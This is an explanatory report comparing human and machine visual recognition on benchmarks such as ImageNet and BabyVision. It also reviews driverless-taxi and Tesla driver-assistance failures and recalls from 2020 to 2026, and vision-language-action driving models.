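total = 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 40% = 93.1%

The model's overall error rate has more than halved, from 15% to 6.9%, but it has not improved on hard pictures. Someone who extrapolated from the overall rate would still expect the model to surpass people soon.

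Mayo and colleagues found something close to this in real models. Within most families of models, larger versions did better on easy pictures but hardly better on hard ones. In a laboratory check with 12 people and 200 pictures, people given 10 seconds were nearly perfect even on the hardest ones, where most models did much worse.

The exception was CLIP, the model trained on captioned pictures that Yan and Elger later used to check gaps in the road. Larger versions of CLIP improved on hard pictures as well as easy ones. Earlier research had found that models improved on tests like ObjectNet only in step with their ImageNet scores, but CLIP did much better on unfamiliar kinds of picture than its ImageNet score would predict. This is the best evidence in this line of research that more varied training data can close the gap. Mayo and colleagues could not explain why CLIP was different, and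 saw signs that the benefit might fade in still larger versions.

### Blurred pictures and elephant skin

Fog, rain or a dirty lens can degrade a picture of an ordinary object. In 2017 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on degraded pictures, and people recognised more of them correctly. To find out why, the team later made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while networks trained on ImageNet mostly answered "elephant". Noise and blur destroy texture before they destroy an outline, so a recogniser that relies on texture should fail before one that relies on shape.

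In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues again compared people with models, this time using newer models, some trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains. The best models now did better than people on most of the sets of distorted images, but their mistakes still differed from people's.

This seems to contradict what Mayo and colleagues found, but the two teams gave people different amounts of time. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, which is too short for a second look. The people who were nearly perfect on hard pictures had 10 seconds. The test with distorted pictures also differed in having only 16 possible answers. A reasonable reading is that by 2021 machines recognised degraded pictures better than people who had only a glance, but not better than people who could keep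 looking.

### Puzzles for children, 2026

Current vision-language models can do much more than choose a label, and researchers now test them with questions about pictures. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 puzzles like those in children's books and developmental tests. Solving them takes hardly any knowledge or language. The tasks include finding a matching shadow, counting the blocks in a pile, and following a tangled line to the bin at its other end.

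The team published its results in January 2026. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The team also gave 20 of the puzzles to four groups of 20 children, aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Gemini scored higher than the typical three-year-old but about 20 points lower than the typical six-year-old. All the children came from one school, so the age comparisons are only a rough guide.

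Those models are no longer current. *ResVision* (2026), published in November, gives BabyVision results averaged over four models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It also tests a method that changes how a model resizes a picture and lets it inspect details without losing sight of their surroundings. The last row below weights the four skills by their number of puzzles:

| Skill | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, January | Four models, November | The four with ResVision |
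|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 92.3% | 46.2% | 42.3% | 78.1% |
| Recognising patterns | 97.8% | 53.9% | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| Judging 3D shape and space | 94.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% | 68.1% |
| Following lines and paths | 94.6% | 43.4% | 40.0% | 50.7% |
| All puzzles | 94.1% | 49.7% | 44.0% | 71.5% |

Gemini was well ahead of its rivals in January, and the November figures are averages across four models, so they do not show the best model's score. Lower averages in November therefore do not mean that models got worse. The leading model of late 2026 may well score higher than any figure in the table.

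The gain from 44.0% to 71.5% came from changing how the models look at a picture, and resembles the sudden improvement when ResNet's designers added shortcuts. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they turn the picture into something like a verbal description, which loses the exact curve of an edge or the path of a line. That may be part of the reason, but the 36-point improvement on fine details suggests that the models were also not getting a good enough view of the picture.

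Models' scores on following a line improved by only 11 points. In January, models often switched to the wrong line where two lines crossed, a mistake that people notice at once. These results are weak evidence about whether a car will lose track of a pedestrian, because the puzzles use still drawings and cars have separate software for tracking.

Kimi K3 answered each question in the ResVision study three times and got about 24% of them wrong all three times. The method cut this share to about 15%. Combining several scans does little to remove such consistent mistakes.

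Other tests from 2026 measure knowledge as well as sight. WorldVQA, a set of 3,500 questions from Moonshot AI, tests whether models can give the exact name of a thing, such as the breed of a dog or the species of a flower. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* reports a top score of 47.4%, for Gemini 3 Pro, which has since been overtaken as a leading model. Gemini 3 Pro gave a confidence of at least 95% for more than 85% of its answers, although fewer than half were right. This overconfidence is more worrying for driving than the low score.

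Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports November results for the newest models on 161 tasks that involve interpreting scientific images. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, and answered 103 tasks correctly on all three attempts, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Careful inspection did not guarantee a better answer, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to its 59%. These scores show that the best models still misread images, but not how the models compare with drivers, most of whom would struggle with scientific images.

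### From pictures to roads

There is a fairly strong case that machines have caught up with people at naming objects in photographs. By 2020 the best networks matched a trained person on ImageNet's corrected labels, and by 2021 they were more accurate on most distorted pictures than people who had only a first glance. CLIP's results then showed that varied training data could help with odd pictures as well as ordinary ones. The BabyVision puzzles are a weak objection, since a model that can't follow a tangled line might still reliably recognise an armchair.

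Machine vision still trails human vision in recognising hard pictures, judging spatial relations, following a line, and detecting when an answer is unreliable. Most of the evidence on hard pictures is from 2023, and models have changed a great deal since, so that gap may now be smaller.

Driving also differs from all of these tests because they use still pictures. On a road, an object's shift against its background helps both people and software that compares successive frames to separate it from the tarmac. Nobody can tell from the tests whether people or the software lose more without this help.

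The objects are also close. Mayo and colleagues cropped each picture around its object and displayed it 8 degrees wide. An armchair one metre across fills 8 degrees at a distance of

0.5 ÷ tan(4°) ≈ 7 metres

which a car at 100 km/h covers in about a quarter of a second. At 50 metres, where a driver could still do something about it, the chair is only about 1.1 degrees wide. A person or a model that does well on the cropped pictures might do much worse at that distance.

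In 10 seconds, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres, so a driver rarely gets as long to look as the people in the laboratory did. But a driver gets more than a 200-millisecond flash, and the object grows larger as the car approaches. The fairest comparison would probably use a viewing time between those of the two experiments. Time is also a problem for the models, because Chen and colleagues ran them at their highest reasoning settings, whereas a car has to process data as fast as its lidar supplies it.

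Like ImageNet's error rate, these scores count all mistakes equally. Suppose that, in 10,000 pictures of roads, a machine makes 100 mistakes and a person makes 300, but the machine labels a solid object "road" 10 times and the person does so only 3 times. An accuracy score would rank the machine first, even though it made more than three times as many dangerous mistakes.

Human accuracy also depends on attention. In the viewing-time experiment, online participants were about 10 points less accurate than laboratory participants when both had 10 seconds to look, which Mayo and colleagues attributed to distraction. A machine could therefore be more accurate than a distracted person but less accurate than an attentive one on the same pictures.

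None of these experiments directly compared how well people and machines recognise unusual objects in the road. The police test after the Tempe crash came closer, but its conditions were unrealistically easy. A proper comparison could start from Mayo and colleagues' method, using short clips of distant debris instead of cropped photographs. They estimate that measuring a collection of pictures costs a few hundred dollars, and recommend doing so for applications where mistakes have serious consequences, such as self-driving cars.

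## What driverless taxis and driver-assistance systems got wrong, 2020 to 2026

Cruise, then a General Motors company, ran its first driverless trip in San Francisco in 2020. Driverless taxis have since become ordinary in several American cities, and regulators have documented their failures. Most of Waymo's recalls involved cars that detected something but then responded to it wrongly. Tesla's driver-assistance system had a more basic problem in glare and dust, where it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

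A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, and describe a remedy. For driverless taxis, the remedy is usually new software or a limit on where the cars may go, so these recalls seldom involve returning a car to a garage. The manufacturer explains in some detail what the software did, but this is the company's own diagnosis.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

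In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a hinge. According to Cruise, the car had detected the bus but predicted its movement wrongly, because the software relied on the front section, which the car could no longer see. The car therefore reacted too late to the rear section right in front of it.

In August another Cruise car drove into a construction site and got stuck in wet concrete. Wet concrete is flat and grey like a road, and people mostly know to avoid it because of the cones and workers around it. The car may therefore have failed to recognise that the road was closed, rather than failed to recognise the concrete, but this incident alone is not enough to tell.

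The most serious case happened on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and fled, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The Times of San Diego's *2 California Agencies Suspend Licenses for Cruise Driverless Cars Over Safety Concerns* (2023) quotes Cruise as saying that the car detected a collision and stopped, then tried to pull over to avoid causing a further hazard, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

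Pulling over, though sensible after most collisions, was disastrous here because the woman was under the car, which the software apparently did not detect. Cruise said it would add the case to its simulations so that its cars could better determine whether to pull over or stay where they were.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, which grounded about 150 cars in San Francisco. It also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said the video it first saw ended when the car stopped, and that it learned of the dragging only from NHTSA. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video.

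### A towed truck, a pole and a chain

Waymo issued its first recall after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix while it was being towed, according to The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024). Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole* reports that Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the vehicle towing it. The truck did not point the way it was travelling, and the software predicted its path wrongly.

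Pickups and tow trucks are both common on American roads, so only the combination was unusual. The second collision also supports the warning by Koopman, Kane and Black that cars with the same software share its defects, since nobody could have fixed the fault in the few minutes between the two collisions.

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a telephone pole at 8 mph (13 km/h) while pulling over in an alley. The poles there stood at street level instead of on a kerb. Engadget reports that the software had given the pole a low damage score, which the planner presumably treated as a sign that hitting it would do little harm. To score the pole, the software must have detected something there. Waymo updated all 672 of its cars.

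The third recall, in 2025, is the Waymo recall most relevant to unusual objects. It covered 1,212 cars and followed 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) says that NHTSA had been investigating since May 2024, after 22 reported incidents. Several involved what the regulator called "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

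A chain across a driveway is thin, so it returns few lidar points and covers few pixels. When the software failed with chains, it most likely didn't detect them. That explanation is less likely for gates, which are large. The software may have detected some gates but misjudged whether they would open.

### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then setting off again too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, gives the sequence:

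1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for the bus.
2. The software predicted what the drivers around it intended to do.
3. From this it concluded that the car was in the way of the bus, or of another vehicle with priority.
4. A separate rule told the car not to hold up such vehicles, so it drove on.

The rule had not caused this behaviour until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicted other drivers' intentions. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a bus took precedence. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

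In this case, a change to one part of the system made the cars worse at something they had handled better a month earlier, even though their average score over all driving might well have gone up with that release. People who argue that self-driving cars are improving rapidly tend to assume that each version of the software is at least as good as the last.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. An NHTSA official emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo car and was still in the road when the car drove past the bus, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

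The district also helped Waymo train its cars to deal with school buses, but the violations continued. At least five on the district's list came after Waymo had told it about the fix. Some of the five might have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the rollout took 12 days, but that cannot explain the later ones. The NTSB is investigating a case from January 2026, as Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says that most of the violations happened after Waymo had reported the remedy as deployed.

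Nobody has published a full explanation of why cars kept passing buses after the fix. Waymo reported that its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which suggests that some cars were already doing so before September, for other reasons. If so, removing the September fault would only have returned the rate to its old level.

This also suggests why the district's help may have achieved little. More recordings of buses help a system that does not recognise a bus or its stop arm, but in the failure Waymo describes, the car had already stopped for the bus, so it did not need more training in recognising one.

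Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so before it decided on the recall. The company says its updated cars do better than human drivers at this, which may be true even if the fault has not been fully fixed.

### A child behind a parked car, and a city without power

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026).

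Energy grows with the square of speed, so braking removed about 88% of it:

remaining energy = (6 ÷ 17)² ≈ 12%

Waymo argues that an attentive person would have hit the child harder. If its account is right, neither detection nor recognition failed, because the SUV blocked the car's sensors from detecting the child. But 17 mph may still have been too fast, since a careful driver slows down on a street full of parked cars beside a school even before any child is in sight.

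During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars caused the opposite problem by stopping when they were confused. Waymo reported in a filing with California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, that its cars had stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times at the height of the outage. Over 96% of the cars eventually drove on by themselves, and staff had to collect the rest. Hundreds of stationary cars in a city without power get in the way of everyone else, including fire engines, and the problem grows with the size of the fleet.

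### Slowing down for a flood, then driving in

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it.

Water is hard to judge because cameras and lidar show little of its depth. People look at how far it comes up the kerb or the wheels of a parked car. The software recognised enough to treat the water as a possible danger, but it failed by slowing down instead of stopping. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle of uncertain depth, but it doesn't keep the car out of impassable water.

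The recall covered 3,791 cars. Waymo's first remedy was to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood, using weather data and changes to its maps. This helps, but it doesn't make the cars better at judging water. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to send an amended report describing an actual remedy. A Waymo spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was working on further software safeguards (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, 2026).

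The restrictions did not at first stop Waymo's cars from entering flooded streets, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo's freeway failures came in three rounds, with a fix after each of the first two. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first two. Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made its cars better at noticing and responding to closures.

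On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo took its cars off the freeways again. One couple's ride that month ended with police chasing the car. Elliot Slade, one of the passengers, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights, and the car sped up.

Waymo says that in some of these 13 incidents the software did not recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The planner may have rated an empty closed lane as safer than staying behind or beside another vehicle, which is a natural mistake for software designed mainly to avoid collisions.

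In the second cause, as in the school-bus fault, two reasonable rules conflicted and the software ranked them wrongly. Cruise's rule about pulling over after a collision failed in a similar way. Better recognition alone would not have prevented these failures, because designers also have to decide which rule takes priority, even for combinations they may not have thought of.

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that entered a zone anyway. It began returning cars to the freeways on 25 June and finished the update four days later.

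The third round came in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's November recall papers list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo said that none caused a collision or injury.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police who were running a traffic break, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

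In a traffic break, one or more police cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can overtake. This gives crews time to clear debris or a crash further on. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that the first one he met confused him. He slowed down and stayed behind it anyway, because the police obviously didn't want anyone to overtake. Although he had never seen a traffic break, he could work out what to do from what he knew about the police. The Waymo car presumably detected the police cars but did not infer that it should stay behind them.

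In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says of the freeway incidents that an automated car can identify everything on the road and make sophisticated judgements about it, but often "can't understand context". He also thinks the data shows that automated cars are safer than human drivers.

### California's bar, and the position in December

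On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" and noted that the latest incidents had happened after an earlier restriction and the corrective work that followed the incidents in May. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will lift the ban. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets. It continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel and kept its ordinary street service running.

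Koopman called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and welcomed it. He said it hurts Waymo's business mainly at airports, which are slow to reach by surface streets.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. Reports differ on how many cars they cover. Rivers gives 4,488 cars of the fifth and sixth generations, and says each recall appears to cover the whole fleet. The figure of 3,871 is from the June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver.

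At the end of November 2026, Waymo was still developing a final fix for its problem with closed lanes. Its only remedy so far was to keep its cars off the freeway, so its driverless freeway service remained suspended across the country.

### When the police officer disappears from view

The other November recall began with a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to the filing, as described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction seemed clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

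The car had detected the officer, recognised the signal and obeyed it, but it had no way to keep following the instruction once the officer was out of sight. The Uber car in Tempe had a related fault. Its software discarded Herzberg's previous positions, which it still needed, each time it reclassified her.

None of the picture tests can reveal this kind of error, because a single still picture can't show whether a model retains information from earlier images. Waymo installed a software fix across its fleet between mid-September and 6 November, before the recall became public.

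CarPro's *NHTSA to driverless cars get out of the way* reports that NHTSA told developers in a letter that emergency scenes are part of everyday driving, not rare edge cases to sort out later. Fleets will also keep meeting school buses and roadworks. Waymo's biggest problems in 2026 came less from strange objects than from familiar ones that changed what the car was supposed to do, like Koopman's example of a stop sign held by a construction worker.

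### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, despite its name, and relies entirely on cameras. A separate function, called degradation detection, is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is impaired.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving (FSD) killed Johna Story, aged 71, on an Arizona highway. She had got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic after an earlier crash, and the sun glare was strong. Her family settled with Tesla in June 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入*, 2026).

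She was the one person killed in the four crashes that prompted NHTSA's October 2024 investigation. In March 2026 the regulator moved to an engineering analysis, usually the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD either did not detect that glare, fog or dust was impairing its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before the impact. NHTSA learned of more such crashes from Tesla's answers to its questions. In each of those additional crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

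A warning at that point is nearly useless. A driver who is not expecting trouble needs perhaps one or two seconds to respond, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 to 56 metres in that time. The driver may also have relaxed because the system seemed to be working well.

In these crashes, the cameras failed to pick out the vehicle ahead, and the system also failed to detect that it could not see well. The second failure matters more in driver assistance, because a system that warns the driver when it can't see gives them a chance to react. Lidar models show the same weakness when they assign wrong labels with high confidence, but here the evidence comes from crashes.

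Tesla updated its degradation detection after the fatal crash, but by its own analysis the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents. The true number of incidents may be higher, since NHTSA thinks that limits in how Tesla records and labels its data could have led the company to under-report crashes.

The investigation was still open in the summer. On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, due by 12 August, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer. 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Electrek, says one request concerns an internal Tesla document about radar. The regulator reportedly thinks the document may show what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of a system without radar. NHTSA is also looking at a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

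### Are cameras enough?

Tesla removed the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021. Elon Musk argued that because people drive by sight, cameras and a neural network are the "only way" to a general solution. He also argued that Tesla's vision had become so good that radar lowered the system's signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that it added more confusion than information.

Two sensors can be worse than one if the software has a bad rule for deciding which to trust when they disagree. For example, a metal sign above the road can return a radar echo much like that of a stopped car, so radar may report an obstacle when the cameras do not. Similarly, adding a camera made one lidar network worse at flagging unknown objects on DriveOSS.

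A made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose that in thick dust the cameras miss one vehicle in 100 and the radar also misses one in 100, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle, it misses only

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If each sensor raises one every 1,000 miles, the car gets one about every 500 miles. Requiring both sensors to agree would remove nearly all the false alarms, but the car would then miss about one vehicle in 50. Musk is right that a second sensor has a drawback, but it seems unlikely to outweigh the benefit when the cameras can detect almost nothing.

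The comparison with human drivers is also weaker than it sounds, because low sun blinds people too. Glare apparently contributed to the earlier crash at the scene in Arizona. A camera system that saw only as well as a person would have the same trouble there. An obvious way to exceed human vision is to use a sensor that does not depend on visible light.

Jalopnik makes this case and says that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. That is fair for radar, but it understates how much fog affects lidar. According to 凤凰网科技, Musk later conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, though he maintained that no radar then available was good enough. High-resolution radars have since become common, which weakens his reason for leaving them out.

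Tesla says it has improved both its cameras and its software. A better network may learn to find a car ahead that is faintly visible through the glare. But if the sun has turned that part of the picture white, the information needed to find the car is gone. The argument for rapid improvement relies on better recognition software, which would not help in that case, however much data it was trained on.

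But extra sensors would not have prevented most of Waymo's failures. Its cars carried lidar, radar and cameras when they drove past the school buses and into the flood. The dispute over sensors is mostly about detection, and Waymo's record suggests that a company can detect objects well and still have many other problems to solve.

### What recalls cannot show

Waymo's cars all run similar software, so the company reports the whole fleet as defective after a handful of incidents. The June report, for instance, lists all 3,871 cars as defective on the basis of 13 incidents. Recalls grew from 444 cars in February 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026 mainly because Waymo bought more cars.

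Recall reports also list failures without showing how often the cars succeeded. In May 2026 Waymo said that it provided over half a million trips a week. At that rate its cars would have made about 2.9 million trips between 1 October and 9 November, so the 11 closed-lane incidents in that time work out at one per 260,000 trips. This figure understates how often the cars fail at closed lanes, because most trips do not use a freeway and few of those that do meet a closed lane. The failure rate depends on how many closures the cars met, which Waymo knows roughly but the public does not. If they met 1,100, the rate would be 1%, and if they met 110, it would be 10%.

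For the same reason, the 11 incidents in the autumn cannot show whether the June software was better than what it replaced. Comparing them with the 13 in April and May requires knowing how many closures the cars met in each period. Counts alone can mislead. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

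The record also probably over-represents failures that break a traffic law and under-represents small errors of recognition. When a car illegally passes a school bus, there is a witness and often a camera on the bus. But there is nothing to report if a car mistakes a cardboard box for a rock and steers round it, or drives over debris without damage. None of these recalls concerns an object like the armchair on a motorway. The cars may handle such objects well or seldom meet them, or the encounters may rarely end in anything that a company must report.

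The table groups the failures by the stage at which each mainly occurred. It counts a wrong prediction as a failure to act, because the software had already found the object.

| Main failure | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| To detect | Tesla FSD in glare, fog and dust | Lost or never detected vehicles ahead; late or missing warnings |
| Probably to detect | Waymo, chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | 16 collisions, no injuries |
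| To recognise | Waymo, Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | Drove past closure signs six times |
| Probably to recognise | Cruise, wet concrete, 2023 | Drove into a construction site and got stuck |
| To recognise, then to act | Cruise, dragged pedestrian, 2023 | Pulled over with a woman under the car |
| To recognise or to act | Waymo, freeway construction and closed lanes, May to November 2026 | Entered closed lanes; the May incidents had both causes |
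| To act | Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | Predicted the bus's movement from its hidden front section |
| To act | Waymo, towed truck, 2024 | Predicted the wrong path for a truck under tow |
| To act | Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Gave the pole a low damage score |
| To act | Waymo, school buses, from 2025 | Stopped, then drove on to avoid blocking other vehicles |
| To act | Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Slowed for the water, then entered it |
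| To act | Waymo, police hand signal, May 2026 | Moved off when traffic hid the officer |

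## Driving models that reason about rare scenes, 2023 to 2026

Many of Waymo's failures involved familiar things in situations that its software misjudged. Engineers cannot define a class or write a rule for every such situation. The chip company NVIDIA argues that handling rare events takes more than detecting objects and predicting their motion. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to give driving models general knowledge instead. They take a vision-language model, which has learned about things such as mattresses and roadworks, and train it to plan a path as well. They call the result a vision-language-action model.

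Training such a model on written explanations of driving decisions seems to improve the paths it plans in rare scenes. But the explanations it writes while driving have surprisingly little effect on where it steers.

### From camera frames to a path

NVIDIA publishes a family of these models, called Alpamayo, which other developers can adapt. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), its researchers explain how one version gets from pictures to a path:

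1. Cameras around the car supply a series of pictures. An encoder turns each one, at 448 by 280 pixels, into 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes.
2. A language model processes these tokens together with the car's recent movements and, optionally, a route instruction.
3. It writes a short explanation that gives a driving decision and its causes, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is crossing.
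4. A second network, the path decoder, starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a path for about the next six seconds.

The decoder's output is an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second, from which the system calculates the car's positions. For the speed, the formula is

new speed = old speed + 0.1 × acceleration

A car at 27.8 m/s (100 km/h) that brakes at 5 m/s² slows to 27.3 m/s after one 0.1-second step. Planning this way rules out paths that no car could follow, such as a sudden jump sideways.

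To teach the model to write explanations, NVIDIA needed recordings with explanations attached. People and labelling software write these by choosing at most one of seven decisions about speed and at most one of eight about steering, then describing the causes in free text. A mattress can therefore appear in an explanation even though nobody defined a class for it. The fixed list of decisions does less harm than a fixed list of objects would, because a car can do only a few things.

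NVIDIA compared a small version of the model with one it had trained only on paths. On difficult scenes, the explanations reduced the average error over six seconds from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, or 13%. The reduction was 5% on a broader test, so explanations helped more on difficult scenes, as they should. But each model had six attempts and only the closest counted, so the measure is lenient in the same way as ImageNet's top-5 error.

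### A mattress slides off a van

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, 40 metres behind a van, when a mattress on the van's roof starts to slide. Two seconds later, the mattress drops into the lane.

A closed-set detector has no class for mattresses. While the mattress is on the van's roof, the detector probably draws one box around the whole shape, labels it "van" and reports its speed. The prediction stage predicts that everything in the box will continue along the lane at 100 km/h. Once the mattress is on the road, the detector may label it as another vehicle or as road, or report nothing.

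An occupancy model divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which ones are filled, without identifying what fills them. It could mark the fallen mattress as filled space, so the planner could avoid it. But the model also learns from recordings and can make mistakes. If its cells are 40 cm high, a mattress 25 cm thick fills only part of the bottom layer, which may also contain the road surface. And while the mattress is still on the van's roof, the filled cells don't show that it is about to fall.

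In the two seconds before the fall, a reasoning model could infer from the mattress's tilt and a loose strap that the load will probably come off, that the mattress will then slow down quickly, and that other drivers may brake or swerve. The sensible response is to ease off the accelerator at once.

Some rough figures show what that is worth. Assume that the mattress slows at 6 metres per second squared once it is on the road, and that the car can brake at the same rate. Both then need the same distance to stop from 100 km/h, so the car has only the original 40-metre gap to use up before it starts to brake:

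40 ÷ 27.8 = 1.4 seconds

If the car instead slows gently, at 2 metres per second squared, during the two seconds before the fall, the gap grows to 44 metres and the car's speed drops to 23.8 m/s (86 km/h). From that speed it needs 47 metres to stop, while the mattress slides 64 metres:

(44 + 64 − 47) ÷ 23.8 = 2.6 seconds

The time left to start braking hard nearly doubles, and the model does not have to predict exactly where the mattress will land.

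### Two collections of rare scenes

Testing such models takes many rare scenes, which are hard to collect. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo assembled 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, or about 22 hours in total, although the paper gives the total as about 12. Software first searched Waymo's driving logs for scenes such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in and debris on the road. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, it selected 0.1% of the distance. People then reviewed the selection and kept 30%, or about 0.03% of the total distance.

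Waymo did not want to score models only by their distance from the path that the car actually took, because several paths can be equally good. For each scene, raters gave three possible paths a score from 0 to 10, deducting two points for a major fault, such as an unsafe manoeuvre, and one for a minor fault, such as unnecessary braking. A model earns a rated path's full score if it stays close enough to it. At 40 km/h or more, this means within 4 metres lengthways and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, with wider limits after five. Beyond the limit, the score falls quickly:

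score = rater's score × 0.1^(error ÷ allowed error − 1)

After three seconds, a model that is 5 metres behind a path rated 10 gets 10 × 0.1^0.25, or 5.6. If it is back within the limit after five seconds, it gets 10 for that moment, and its average is 7.8. No model gets less than 4 for a scene, even if it turns the wrong way.

Six entries with detailed reports scored between 7.54 and 7.99. A lightweight network without a language model scored lowest, and Poutine, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning, scored highest. But AutoVLA, which also writes out its reasoning, scored 7.56, below two models that do not. Poutine's developers also trained it to maximise this score. The entries differ in too many ways to show how much the reasoning helped.

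When Waymo trained a model on 2,037 of its rare scenes, the model's score on a similar internal test rose from 7.14 to 7.22, no more than the gain from adding cameras. This is modest support for Karpathy's plan to collect rare scenes and train on them, though a fleet could collect many more scenes than Waymo used.

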